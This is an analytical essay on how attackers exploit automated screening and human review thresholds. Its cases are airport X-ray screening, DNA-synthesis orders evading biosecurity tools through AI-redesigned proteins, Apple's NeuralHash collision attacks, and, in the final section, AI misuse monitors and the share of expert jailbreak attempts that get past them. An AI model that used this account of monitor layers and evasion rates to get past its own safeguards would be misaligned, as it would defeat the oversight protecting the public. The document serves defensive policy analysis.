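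The choice of inserted threats also matters. In a laboratory search for letters, inserting known targets with feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the inserted target matched the one people later had to find. Inserting pictures of guns may therefore keep officers good at finding guns without helping them much with an unfamiliar bomb. People missed 52% of the rarest targets in Wolfe's mixed test, which is consistent with this.

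An airport that wants to measure *h* should also insert test images without an alarm box, because a successful attack on the software doesn't set off an alarm. The images should include the kinds of items that the software accepted during testing. Officers' success at finding items the software normally flags is weak evidence of how well they would find the attacks that reach the accepted queue. Automation bias could widen the gap between these two detection rates, since officers may search less carefully when the software has found nothing.

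For every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, some US airports failed to send TSA complete results from threat image projection, partly because of incompatible software. TSA also did not look for national trends in the results it had. GAO considered the data too unreliable to publish, so these years of testing produced no national catch rate.

### Undercover tests

Threat image projection tests only the screener's decision about an image. In a covert test, someone carries a simulated weapon or bomb through the checkpoint, so the result also depends on the scanner, the hand search and whether staff follow procedure. A covert test comes closer to measuring what an organisation most wants to know, but testers can't tell which step caused a failure unless they record each one.

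The most widely quoted result is the 95% failure rate from 2015, which Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* attributes to an internal test by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) testified that the 2015 tests were of body scanners, their software and the officers who use them. The 95% figure therefore shouldn't be used in calculations about bags, although some researchers cite it as a miss rate for baggage screeners.

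The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports, but the results are classified. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote an unnamed source who said that officers, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". If inspectors had made five attempts at each airport and 80 of the 100 had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the checkpoints' failure rate would be about 71% to 87%. For a single airport where four of the five attempts succeeded, it would be about 28% to over 99%. So even a large national test might not show which airports need help.

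These figures are also old. In 2022 TSA ordered up to 938 more CT scanners, and it has since changed some procedures. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent undercover audit in which investigators raised serious concerns about screening, including the 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. That audit is also classified, and the CBS report gives no failure rate.

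The 80% failure rate in undercover tests and the 30% miss rate in Wolfe's experiment measure different things. Undercover testers can look for weak points anywhere in the checkpoint, as a real attacker would, whereas Wolfe's observers only had to find tools in pictures. Covert tests can also be too easy. In 2015 TSA concluded that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programmes were unreliable. According to GAO, the pass rates, which remain secret, probably overstated officers' real performance. TSA later hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check.

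The two methods work best together. Test images are cheap enough to provide a large sample every day, and occasional covert tests can show whether that sample is misleading. If officers find 90% of test images but miss most of the simulated bombs that undercover testers carry in bags, the airport should find out which step failed before it uses 90% as *h*.

### Attacks on the detection software

*X-Adv* (2023) found that attacks with physical objects could easily fool software that detects prohibited items in X-ray images, including commercial systems. The researchers proposed countermeasures and told two X-ray inspection companies and an airport user about the problem.

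These were laboratory experiments, so their success rates don't show how often an attack would work at a checkpoint. An attacker there might not know which software the airport uses, and would risk arrest with each attempt. The scanners and software have also changed since 2023. Still, the results show that a good detection rate on ordinary bags is not enough evidence to let software clear bags without human review.

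The researchers argue that a real attacker would still find it hard to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage. That protection depends on *h*, which is likely to be lower for accepted bags than in a test with many threats. Under the alarm-only screening that ECAC approved in April 2026, an officer may never see the image of a bag that the software accepts, in which case *h* for that bag is zero.

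## DNA orders whose danger a reviewer cannot see

Laboratories that need a particular gene usually order it from a company. They send the sequence, the string of letters that specifies the DNA, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Nearly all orders are for legitimate research, but some sequences encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses, so many companies screen orders before making anything. The letters may not reveal what the finished protein would do, so a reviewer who is unsure about a sequence has no equivalent of opening a bag after an unclear airport X-ray.

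### How companies screen orders

Screening software compares each order with databases of dangerous sequences, usually called sequences of concern, and flags matches above a threshold. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because very different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

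The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with more than 40 members, has a common protocol that requires a human expert to review every match. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the expert accepts the order, accepts it with further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Basic customer checks cover watchlists, the customer's institution and email address, and the stated purpose. If the software flags the order, staff also look for relevant publications and may ask for evidence such as a grant award or a biosafety approval.

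The industry has argued about the cost of human review since at least 2009, when two large manufacturers proposed dropping it and automatically comparing orders with a preselected list instead. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics considered it less effective than the screening many companies already did, and the manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months.

The software does well on ordinary sequences. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and was more than 97% accurate overall. But the test measured baseline performance, so it gives little evidence of how well the tools detect sequences redesigned to evade them.

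### Variants of 72 dangerous proteins

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) in *Science*. The team used AI design software to create variants of 72 proteins of concern, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. These variants might keep the original protein's function, but screening software might not recognize them. The team tested the screening tools of four companies. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, there were roughly 76,000 variants.

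The first results varied widely between tools. Bruce Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that some tools flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. After the developers updated their software, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants more likely to work, according to the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

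Science News reports that the tools still miss about 3% of variants, but that percentage covers only variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. It is also an average across tools, whereas a manufacturer normally checks an order with only one. With four tools, an average miss rate of 3% could mean that one misses 12% and the others miss none.

The researchers predicted each variant's shape by computer and compared it with the original's, but they made none of these proteins in a laboratory. A similar predicted shape doesn't prove that a protein would work, so some variants that pass screening may do nothing. The share of attempts that would give an attacker a working toxin is therefore probably below 3%.

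Later evidence supports this. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) cites a laboratory test on harmless proteins, which suggested that the design software may not yet be able to keep a protein functional while changing it enough for the updated tools to miss it. But harmless proteins are only stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the result applies only to the design software tested.

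The 2026 study also tested whether the tools still recognised the variants when an order contained them in pieces. Two of the four did so reliably without further changes. One of the others missed too many pieces and the other flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole, so the results don't show how the tools would handle pieces of the variants that most of them had missed.

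### A missed order raises no alarm

As in alarm-only baggage screening, nobody reviews what the software accepts, so the company makes the DNA and ships it. Sending more of these orders to experts would help little if they saw only the sequence. An expert's first step is to look for similar known sequences, which the software has already done without success. Readers in the mammogram tests could at least look for flaws in the image, but a redesigned protein may have no visible flaw, and its sequence looks much like that of any other unfamiliar protein.

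An expert could use other software to predict the protein's shape and compare it with those of known toxins. Wittmann and colleagues note in the 2026 study that this is possible for longer sequences but not for short pieces on their own. If the comparison proved reliable, the company could run it automatically on every order. A person is more useful for checking facts that the sequence doesn't contain, such as whether the customer's laboratory exists and has a plausible use for the protein.

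It is also hard to know how many attacks the software misses. The manufacturer Twist Bioscience has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity there, believes the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. He may well be right, and the good results on ordinary sequences make it unlikely that many crude attempts went unnoticed. But a company can refer only the orders it finds suspicious, so the count is much weaker evidence about redesigned sequences.

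### Flagging more orders

A company could respond to the remaining misses by flagging more sequences. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that adopting the broader definition of concern in updated US guidance increased the number of flagged sequences 4.5-fold in its data set.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that checking the customer costs £73 per flagged order, compared with £0.53 for screening the sequence. If a company receives 120,000 orders a year and flags 1% of them, customer checks on those 1,200 orders cost £87,600. A 4.5-fold increase in flags would add 4,200 flagged orders and £306,600 a year.

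Suppose also that the company receives one malicious redesigned order every two years, that the broader rule flags every such order the old rule would have missed, and that customer checks then stop half of those orders. The extra cost per attack stopped depends heavily on how often attacks succeed under the old rule.

| Redesigned orders the old rule misses | Extra cost per attack stopped |
|---|---|
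| 90% | £1.4 million |
| 12% | £10 million |
| 3% | £41 million |

The 90% is an invented figure for a tool that flags hardly any variants, as some tools did before the updates. If stopping an attack is worth £10 million, the broader rule pays for itself only when the software misses more than about 12% of redesigned orders. Spending £41 million may be too much for a toxin that could harm a few people, but it would be cheap for a virus that could cause a pandemic.

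It is optimistic to assume that the broader rule catches everything. A longer list of dangerous sequences doesn't necessarily help the software recognise redesigned ones. Counting weaker similarity as a match addresses this attack more directly, but in the same study the similarity threshold had the largest effect on the number of flags.

### Checking the customer

Customer checks have the advantage that redesigning a protein doesn't change who ordered it. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes them as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, though not a substitute for sequence screening. But thorough checks usually begin only after the software flags an order. To stop orders the software misses, a company has to choose some customers for thorough checks regardless of what they order.

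New customers are an obvious group to check first. Acelas and colleagues estimate that the initial investigation of a customer, excluding any later correspondence, costs $14.04 if a person does all of it, or $1.18 if an AI system gathers the information and a person reviews it. Manually checking 1,000 new customers a year would therefore cost about $14,000. If all the malicious orders in the example came from new customers and the checks stopped half of them, stopping each attack that the updated software missed would cost about $1.9 million, far less than under the broader flagging rule.

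That catch rate is a guess, and the available tests provide little evidence about it. Acelas and colleagues paired 41 profiles of real researchers with simulated orders and compared five AI models with two human experts, both co-authors of the study. The best model got 90.2% of the checks right and the experts 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. At 89% accuracy on each of four checks, about 37% of customers would have at least one wrong result if the errors were independent. Some of those errors wouldn't change the final decision to ship or reject an order, which the study didn't assess.

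More importantly, none of the 41 profiles was deceptive. In an additional test with one fabricated customer, all ten AI configurations noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the false institution as genuine. People might do better, but the study didn't test them on this. Even a perfect identity check won't stop someone who works at a real laboratory and intends to misuse what they buy.

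Customer checks also take longer for honest researchers with few publications or little online presence, many of whom work in poorer countries where biological materials are already hard to get. A company could reduce these delays by keeping a list of verified customers and rechecking them periodically, though it would then depend on those customers keeping their accounts secure.

### Updating the software and rescreening past orders

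Updating the software is the only one of these responses that makes the classifier better at recognising redesigned sequences. But it protects only future orders, so the company should also run old orders through the new version.

Acelas and colleagues cite a cost of £0.10 per order for screening gene-length sequences. At that price, the company in the example could rescreen eight years of orders, 960,000 in all, for £96,000. If the new software flagged another 0.1% of them, customer checks would add about £70,000. The company would pay the total of about £166,000 once, whereas the broader flagging rule costs £306,600 every year.

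Rescreening can't bring back DNA that a customer has already received, but the company can still ask the customer what happened to it and, if necessary, alert the authorities. Rescreening can also show whether anyone used the weakness before the update, which the company could never learn from its flagged orders. Finding nothing is only partly reassuring, because the new version misses some variants too.

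The company can rescreen past orders only if it still has the sequences. The IGSC protocol requires members to keep the screening result for every gene sequence for at least eight years, but a company can't rescreen an order from the result alone. UK guidance asks companies to keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. An order that the software wrongly cleared wouldn't have been classed as a sequence of concern at the time, so a company that kept only the required records might have deleted the sequences it later needs to check.

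Updating and rescreening should be the first response to the weakness reported in the *Science* study, because they cost little and the update removed most of the known problem. Thorough checks on new customers are also sensible because they don't depend on the same software. A much broader flagging rule is harder to justify unless a new test shows that the miss rate has risen again.

### How disclosure changed the attack success rate

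The first report on the weakness is dated 27 October 2023, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's project page. The researchers told the affected companies and a few government contacts about the weakness but did not make it public. They followed coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which people who find a flaw give developers time to fix it before announcing it.

Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with variants of a single toxin, so the team then tested the larger set of 72 proteins and improved the software further. Around July 2024 they told the rest of the IGSC about the weakness and where to get the updates. The preprint followed in December 2024 and the *Science* paper in October 2025. By then, the attack success rate for the original tools was nearly two years out of date.

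The updates lowered the rate only for companies that installed them. Publication could have raised the risk for the others, because attackers could learn from it that the weakness existed. The researchers therefore withheld the most sensitive data and code, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who may see them.

The rate can rise again without any change to the screening software. In the 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues expect the current screening method to become less effective as protein-design software improves, and they call for continual retesting. Diggans would like the original study repeated every six months, and pointed out in 2025 that the design tools it used were already two years old.

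A review rule based on a measured attack success rate should therefore have an expiry date. Six months seems reasonable for DNA screening. Some events should also trigger a new test before then:

- A developer releases protein-design software that is clearly better than the software in the last test.
- The company changes its screening software, its threshold or its list of dangerous sequences.
- Someone reports a new way of getting past the screening.
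- Rescreening or an investigation turns up a malicious order that the software missed.
- The legal definition of a dangerous sequence changes.

The rule must also specify what happens if the expiry date passes without a new test. If the company keeps using the old rate, the date has no effect. A safer default is to assume the highest credible rate from earlier tests and extend thorough customer checks to more orders until new results arrive. In the example, that rate would be above the 12% break-even point, so the company would also have to flag more orders. The extra cost gives it a reason to test on time.

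Few companies could run these tests alone. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* puts the number of people working full-time on DNA synthesis security at fewer than 50 worldwide. A shared test, perhaps run by the IGSC or NIST, would make better use of these experts, as long as it gave each company the miss rate of the tool it uses as well as the average across tools.

### Screening rules in the US, the UK and the EU

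In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA manufacturers to screen their customers. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA manufacturer, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. From April 2025, a stricter 2024 framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they followed it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, and another order that year left the framework's future uncertain.

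*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2 October 2026) reported that the federal standard was due to change on 13 October. Companies would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Wittmann and colleagues had written in July that no tool able to predict function in this way was ready for use. The change would also make earlier attack success rates obsolete, since they measure how well software finds variants of listed proteins.

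Current US policy covers federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to other buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require manufacturers to screen orders and customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a narrower House bill, and California is considering its own law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

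In October 2024, the UK published guidance that companies should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The EU Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require companies to screen orders and assess whether customers have a legitimate need for dangerous sequences. The text could still change before it becomes law.

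The IGSC still has the clearest requirement for human review, but membership is voluntary. The US and UK guidance focuses on the result, which is that a company should establish a legitimate use before supplying a dangerous sequence. Acelas and colleagues argue that a person should keep the final decision even if AI gathers the evidence. But a law requiring expert review of every match would not help with redesigned sequences that produce no match, so a requirement to test the software against attacks matters more for this problem.

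The 2023 executive order behind the framework told the Department of Homeland Security to develop such stress tests for screening systems and report on them annually, but the department had not produced them when Trump revoked the order. The Senate bill would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The main provisions listed in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* do not include a requirement that each manufacturer pass an attack test.

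In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the private funder Sentinel Bio proposes a more specific target, that 90% of manufacturers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic attack tests by 2030. Up to one manufacturer in ten could still fail, and publishing their names would show attackers where to order. The plan therefore calls for enough secrecy that attackers can't easily identify the weak manufacturers. A regulator could make the test mandatory for every manufacturer and keep individual results confidential while those that failed fixed their software.

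## Apple's plan to review accounts after 30 photo matches

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. An Apple employee would look at an account only after about 30 of its photographs had matched. Apple later dropped the plan, but the case is still useful because Apple published its reasons for choosing 30. Those reasons are sound for accidental matches, but they don't account for people who cause matches on purpose. Such people want to set off the alarm, unlike the attackers in the baggage and DNA cases, who wanted to avoid it.

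### How the matching would have worked

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes NeuralHash, software that computes a perceptual hash, a short code based on what a picture looks like. Resizing or cropping a picture normally leaves the code unchanged, so an edited copy of a known image still matches. Apple points out that NeuralHash was never trained to recognise abuse. But it sorts photographs into matches and non-matches, so it can produce false positives and false negatives like any other classifier.

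The check had four steps:

1. Child protection organisations would supply the hashes of known images. Apple would use a hash only if organisations under at least two different governments had supplied it.
2. The phone would compare each photograph with an encrypted list of these hashes before uploading it. The phone itself could not tell whether there was a match. It would send the result to Apple in an encrypted "safety voucher", along with a low-resolution copy of the photograph.
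3. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the vouchers for the matching photographs, and only those.
4. A second matching system would check the low-resolution copies, and an employee would look at the ones it confirmed. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States.

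Cryptography would have enforced the threshold in the third step. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten can rebuild it but nine reveal nothing. Each matching photograph would supply one share of the key to that account's vouchers. Below the threshold, Apple could not have opened the vouchers or learned from them which photographs matched. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so Apple couldn't count an account's matches. But this encryption protected only the vouchers, and Apple still had copies of the photographs in iCloud.

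This privacy meant that no reviewer would ever see an account with 20 known abuse images, and that Apple could not have run a random audit to find out how many such accounts there were. The check was also easy to avoid because it applied only to people who used iCloud Photos. Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, concluded in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it.

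### From one photograph in a million to one account in a trillion

Without a threshold, even a very accurate matching system would have created a lot of work for Apple's reviewers. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found 3 false matches. If a billion accounts held 10,000 photographs each, that rate would produce about 300,000 false matches, and an employee would have to look at a private picture for each one.

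Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. For safety, it assumed a false match rate of one in a million instead of the measured 3 in 100 million. Multiplying the assumed rate by the number of photographs in an account gives the expected number of false matches, *m*. If false matches are independent of each other, the chance of at least *k* of them is

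$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-m}\,m^{j}}{j!}.$$

For an account with one million photographs, *m* is 1.

| Matches needed for review | Chance that a harmless account reaches them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 270 |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 14 | 1 in 220 billion |
| 15 | 1 in 3.3 trillion |
| 30 | 1 in 7 × 10³² |

A threshold of 15 would therefore have been enough for a million photographs. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every account held more photographs than its largest real account. Apple didn't publish the size it assumed, but Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* notes that it can be calculated from the other figures. Solving the formula for *m* gives about 6 million photographs.

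The assumed error rate of one in a million adds a further margin of 33 times the measured rate, less than the two orders of magnitude Apple claimed. At the measured rate, a threshold of six matches would have been enough for an account with a million photographs.

The choice of test pictures is a weaker part of the evidence. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million photographs showed, and that false matches may be more common for some kinds of picture. Apple also tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found no false matches. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of tests), this result is compatible with a rate of up to 6 in a million, six times what Apple called its worst case.

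Even at that rate, an account with a million such pictures would have a 2.6 in a trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches. For an account with 10,000 photos, the false match rate would have to exceed about 1 in 1,700 before the chance rose above one in a trillion. So the calculation is convincing for accidental matches, as long as they are close to independent.

### When the matches are deliberate

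The numbers in the table are so small because they treat accidental matches as independent. Raising the threshold from 14 to 15 makes an accidental flag 15 times less likely, because one more accidental match has to occur. An attacker who can make harmless pictures that trigger matches needs to make only one more. If the attacker's method is reliable, 30 matches take about 30 times as much work as one, and the one-in-a-trillion probability no longer applies. Educated Guesswork called Apple's calculation fairly reasonable when there is no attacker, but useless when there is.

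A version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones, and outsiders extracted it in about two weeks. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made several pictures whose hashes matched those of quite different images. They also released software for making more.

These collisions prove that a match in the first system is weak evidence if someone may have made the picture match on purpose, but not that an attacker could have got an innocent person reported. The published examples matched ordinary pictures, whereas a real attack would have needed the hash of an image on Apple's encrypted list. Educated Guesswork expected at least some of those hashes to become known. The extracted code might also have differed from the final version, and Apple had planned two more checks.

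### A second matching system

Apple's main defense against forced false alarms was to run a second perceptual hash on its own servers before anyone looked at the pictures. Apple described this step in a document published on 13 August, the week before the collisions appeared. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered the document the same day.

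The second hash had to be secret, because otherwise an attacker could try to make pictures that matched under both hashes. Secrecy was easier because the second hash wasn't on people's phones. If it leaked, Apple could also replace it without updating every phone.

The second hash also had to be independent of NeuralHash, which is harder to judge. Two systems that rarely agree by accident can still be fooled by the same pictures, for instance if they respond to similar features. Educated Guesswork speculated that the second hash might resemble NeuralHash and suggested that Apple publish how often the two agreed. The most useful figure would have been the share of pictures made to fool NeuralHash that also matched the second hash.

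Abelson and colleagues cite research in which alterations that fooled one perceptual hash often fooled others too. Those alterations stopped known images from matching (evasion). The research is a reason for concern, but it can't provide the missing figure because making a harmless picture match two systems at once is a different task.

Requiring a second system to confirm each match also makes evasion easier, because an image escapes if either system misses it. If each system recognised 95% of known images and their misses were independent, both would recognise only about 90%. Apple could accept this because it cared more about avoiding false accusations than about catching every image. An airport would be wrong to clear a bag whenever either of two detectors found nothing, because missing a weapon is worse than searching a harmless bag.

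### Flooding the reviewers

Apple's human reviewers made the last check, and their task was easier than in most of the earlier cases. They only had to confirm that the pictures showed abuse. An altered mammogram can fool a radiologist, but a harmless picture that happens to match usually still looks harmless. If the pictures didn't show abuse, the account would stay open and engineers would investigate. Forced matches alone were therefore unlikely to lead to a false report.

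Human review does not protect a person who is framed with real abuse images. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists for having them. Both matching systems and the reviewer would correctly confirm the images, but these checks would not show how the images had reached the account.

The other danger is the number of false alarms. Abelson and colleagues warn that protesters, or people who distribute abuse images, could use the published software to overwhelm Apple's detectors with them. Whether the false alarms would also reach the reviewers depends on the second matching system. According to Educated Guesswork, human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police but would work badly with a huge number of cases.

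Suppose 10,000 people each upload 30 harmless pictures made to match NeuralHash, and a reviewer needs two minutes per account. Apple did not specify how many of the 30 pictures the second system had to confirm, so the table uses a minimum of one.

| Share of these pictures that also match the second system | Accounts sent to reviewers | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| All (no second system) | 10,000 | 333 hours |
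| 10% | about 9,580 | 319 hours |
| 1% | about 2,600 | 87 hours |
| 0.1% | about 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in a million | fewer than 1 | under a minute |

A second system that rejects 90% of the pictures would spare the reviewers only about 4% of the accounts, since just one of an account's 30 pictures has to get through for the account to be reviewed. If the same system had to confirm all 30, practically no accounts would reach the reviewers. Any service that counts flags per account, including those run by AI companies, has to decide whether the second check applies to each flag or to the account as a whole.

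The effect of losing 333 hours depends on the size of the team. Facebook had 15,000 moderators at the time, so the loss would have been negligible. A specialist team of ten would have lost about four working days, delaying real cases beyond the ordinary queueing delays in the passport example. The participants could also try again, although Apple's engineers might have changed the second hash by then.

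Abelson and colleagues didn't estimate how many people would take part or how many pictures would pass the second check. Their objection shows that the threshold of 30 gave the reviewers no protection against a deliberate flood, but it doesn't show that the flood would have succeeded. Forced false alarms can also do damage after the queue has cleared. In tests reported in *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), they cut the average accuracy of software that detects attacks on text classifiers by 20 to 71 percentage points. Rusert argues that this would lead moderators to stop trusting the software.

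Apple could have prepared for a flood of false matches by testing the second hash on the published collisions and requiring it to confirm most of an account's matches. Raising the threshold to 60 matches would have helped much less, because attackers would have needed only twice as many pictures, and people with 30 to 59 known abuse images would have escaped review.

### The withdrawal and the EU's scanning rules

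Abelson and colleagues report that Apple delayed the launch after the attacks on NeuralHash became public. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. The system never went into service, so there is no data on how many accounts would have passed the threshold or how the second hash would have performed.

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan for abuse images voluntarily in the EU, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a report by the German news site Netzpolitik. EU privacy law would normally forbid them to scan private messages, so they need an exemption. The previous one expired on 3 April 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, approved a new one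 on 23 July.

The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages (which only the sender and recipient can read), according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by a community-run news site.

Under the voluntary regime, a person must confirm suspected new abuse images, and suspected attempts to groom a child, before a company reports them. For known images, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) describes a simpler process, in which a company reports an image when its hash matches one in a database of verified material. Apple's plan was stricter about known images. Its software looked only for these, but an employee would still have checked every flagged account.

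Skipping human confirmation for known images makes sense if false matches are extremely rare, but experts disagree about how rare they are. Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that the European Commission claims one error in 50 billion images, while a study at the Belgian university KU Leuven found false match rates of up to 10%, particularly for pictures that show only a face. The two figures probably describe different mixes of pictures. In December 2026, more than 600 scientists warned that common matching systems are easy to evade and could lead to false accusations. TechRadar's *Chat Control* adds that the technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, dismissed such concerns as misconceptions.

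Even if the Commission's figure is right for accidental matches, it doesn't apply to pictures that someone has made to match. Under the EU rules, a company could report such a picture before any of its staff had looked at it. Requiring a quick human check when an account suddenly produces many matches would catch many of these pictures before they were reported, with little extra work.

New material creates the opposite problem, because a person must confirm each flag and errors are more common. The scientists say that nobody can currently build a reliable system with an error rate below a few percent. If a company scanned 10 million new pictures a day and wrongly flagged 2%, its staff would have to check 200,000 harmless pictures every day, even without an attacker.

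The 2026 regulation should at least produce better figures on false positives. Companies must keep these as low as the technology allows, correct mistakes without delay, and publish the number and rate for each technology every year. It would help if they also reported how many false matches appeared to be deliberate.

As of 2 December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on permanent rules. At least nine member states want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only if the searches target specific suspects and are approved in advance. Negotiators have also discussed "search plans", in which companies would describe their software and their safeguards against errors, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, another Netzpolitik report. These plans would be a good place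 to require tests with forced false alarms.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But a proposal from the Irish Council presidency, leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's own devices before encryption, which is close to what Apple planned for photographs. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the interim rules will still apply until April 2028.

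## AI misuse monitors and repeated attempts by one user

AI companies count flags per account, much as Apple planned to count matching photographs, but here the attacker wants to avoid being flagged. Each time someone fails to get a request for help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack past the monitor, the account may gain a flag. The company has to decide how many failures to allow before it blocks the account. It can't set that limit from a low success rate on single attempts alone, because most attackers will try more than once.

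### How companies screen a conversation

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a typical arrangement. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and also added two monitors. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a category of biological threat, and blocks it if necessary. Both monitors cover the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

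Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, uses a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. This needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. A second classifier examines the suspicious exchanges, and the system refuses those whose combined score is too high. In a month-long trial alongside real traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of those escalated. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 also work in two stages.

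OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes an added pause for higher-risk uses. If the model's internal activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check blocks or clears the answer.

OpenAI writes in the Astra card that accounts reaching defined risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. Its examples of worrying behaviour include repeated attempts at large-scale searches for software flaws and repeated requests for practical biological help that its policy forbids. The card doesn't give the number of flags that triggers a review. Cunningham and colleagues deal with automatic refusals and don't propose a threshold for human review.

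### What the monitors catch

The 2025 card gives separate results for each layer.

| Safeguard | Test material | Dangerous or relevant items caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Prompts from experts trying to get forbidden answers | 87.9% answered safely | – |
| Fast classifier | Material resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% of biology content | 73.7% |
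| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% of dangerous content | 64.7% |

If the layers fail independently, the share of expert attacks that get past all three is

$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 2.4\%.$$

This is only a rough estimate. The reasoning monitor's test included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so it may do better on a typical attack. But the layers' failures may overlap, as with the altered mammograms. If they overlapped completely, 12.1% of attacks would get through.

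Newer models refuse more attacks on their own. In tests without the monitors, Astra resisted 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking the most dangerous biological help, and 91.5% of those seeking cyber help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attack software wrote the prompts to beat older models. An attacker who adapted to Astra would probably succeed more often than these results suggest.

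The last column of the table doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a smaller share of flags will be correct in ordinary traffic, where dangerous conversations are rarer. Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is more useful because nearly all users are honest, so it is close to the false alarm rate for traffic as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues compare this refusal rate with 0.38% for the company's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

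### How red teams test the monitors

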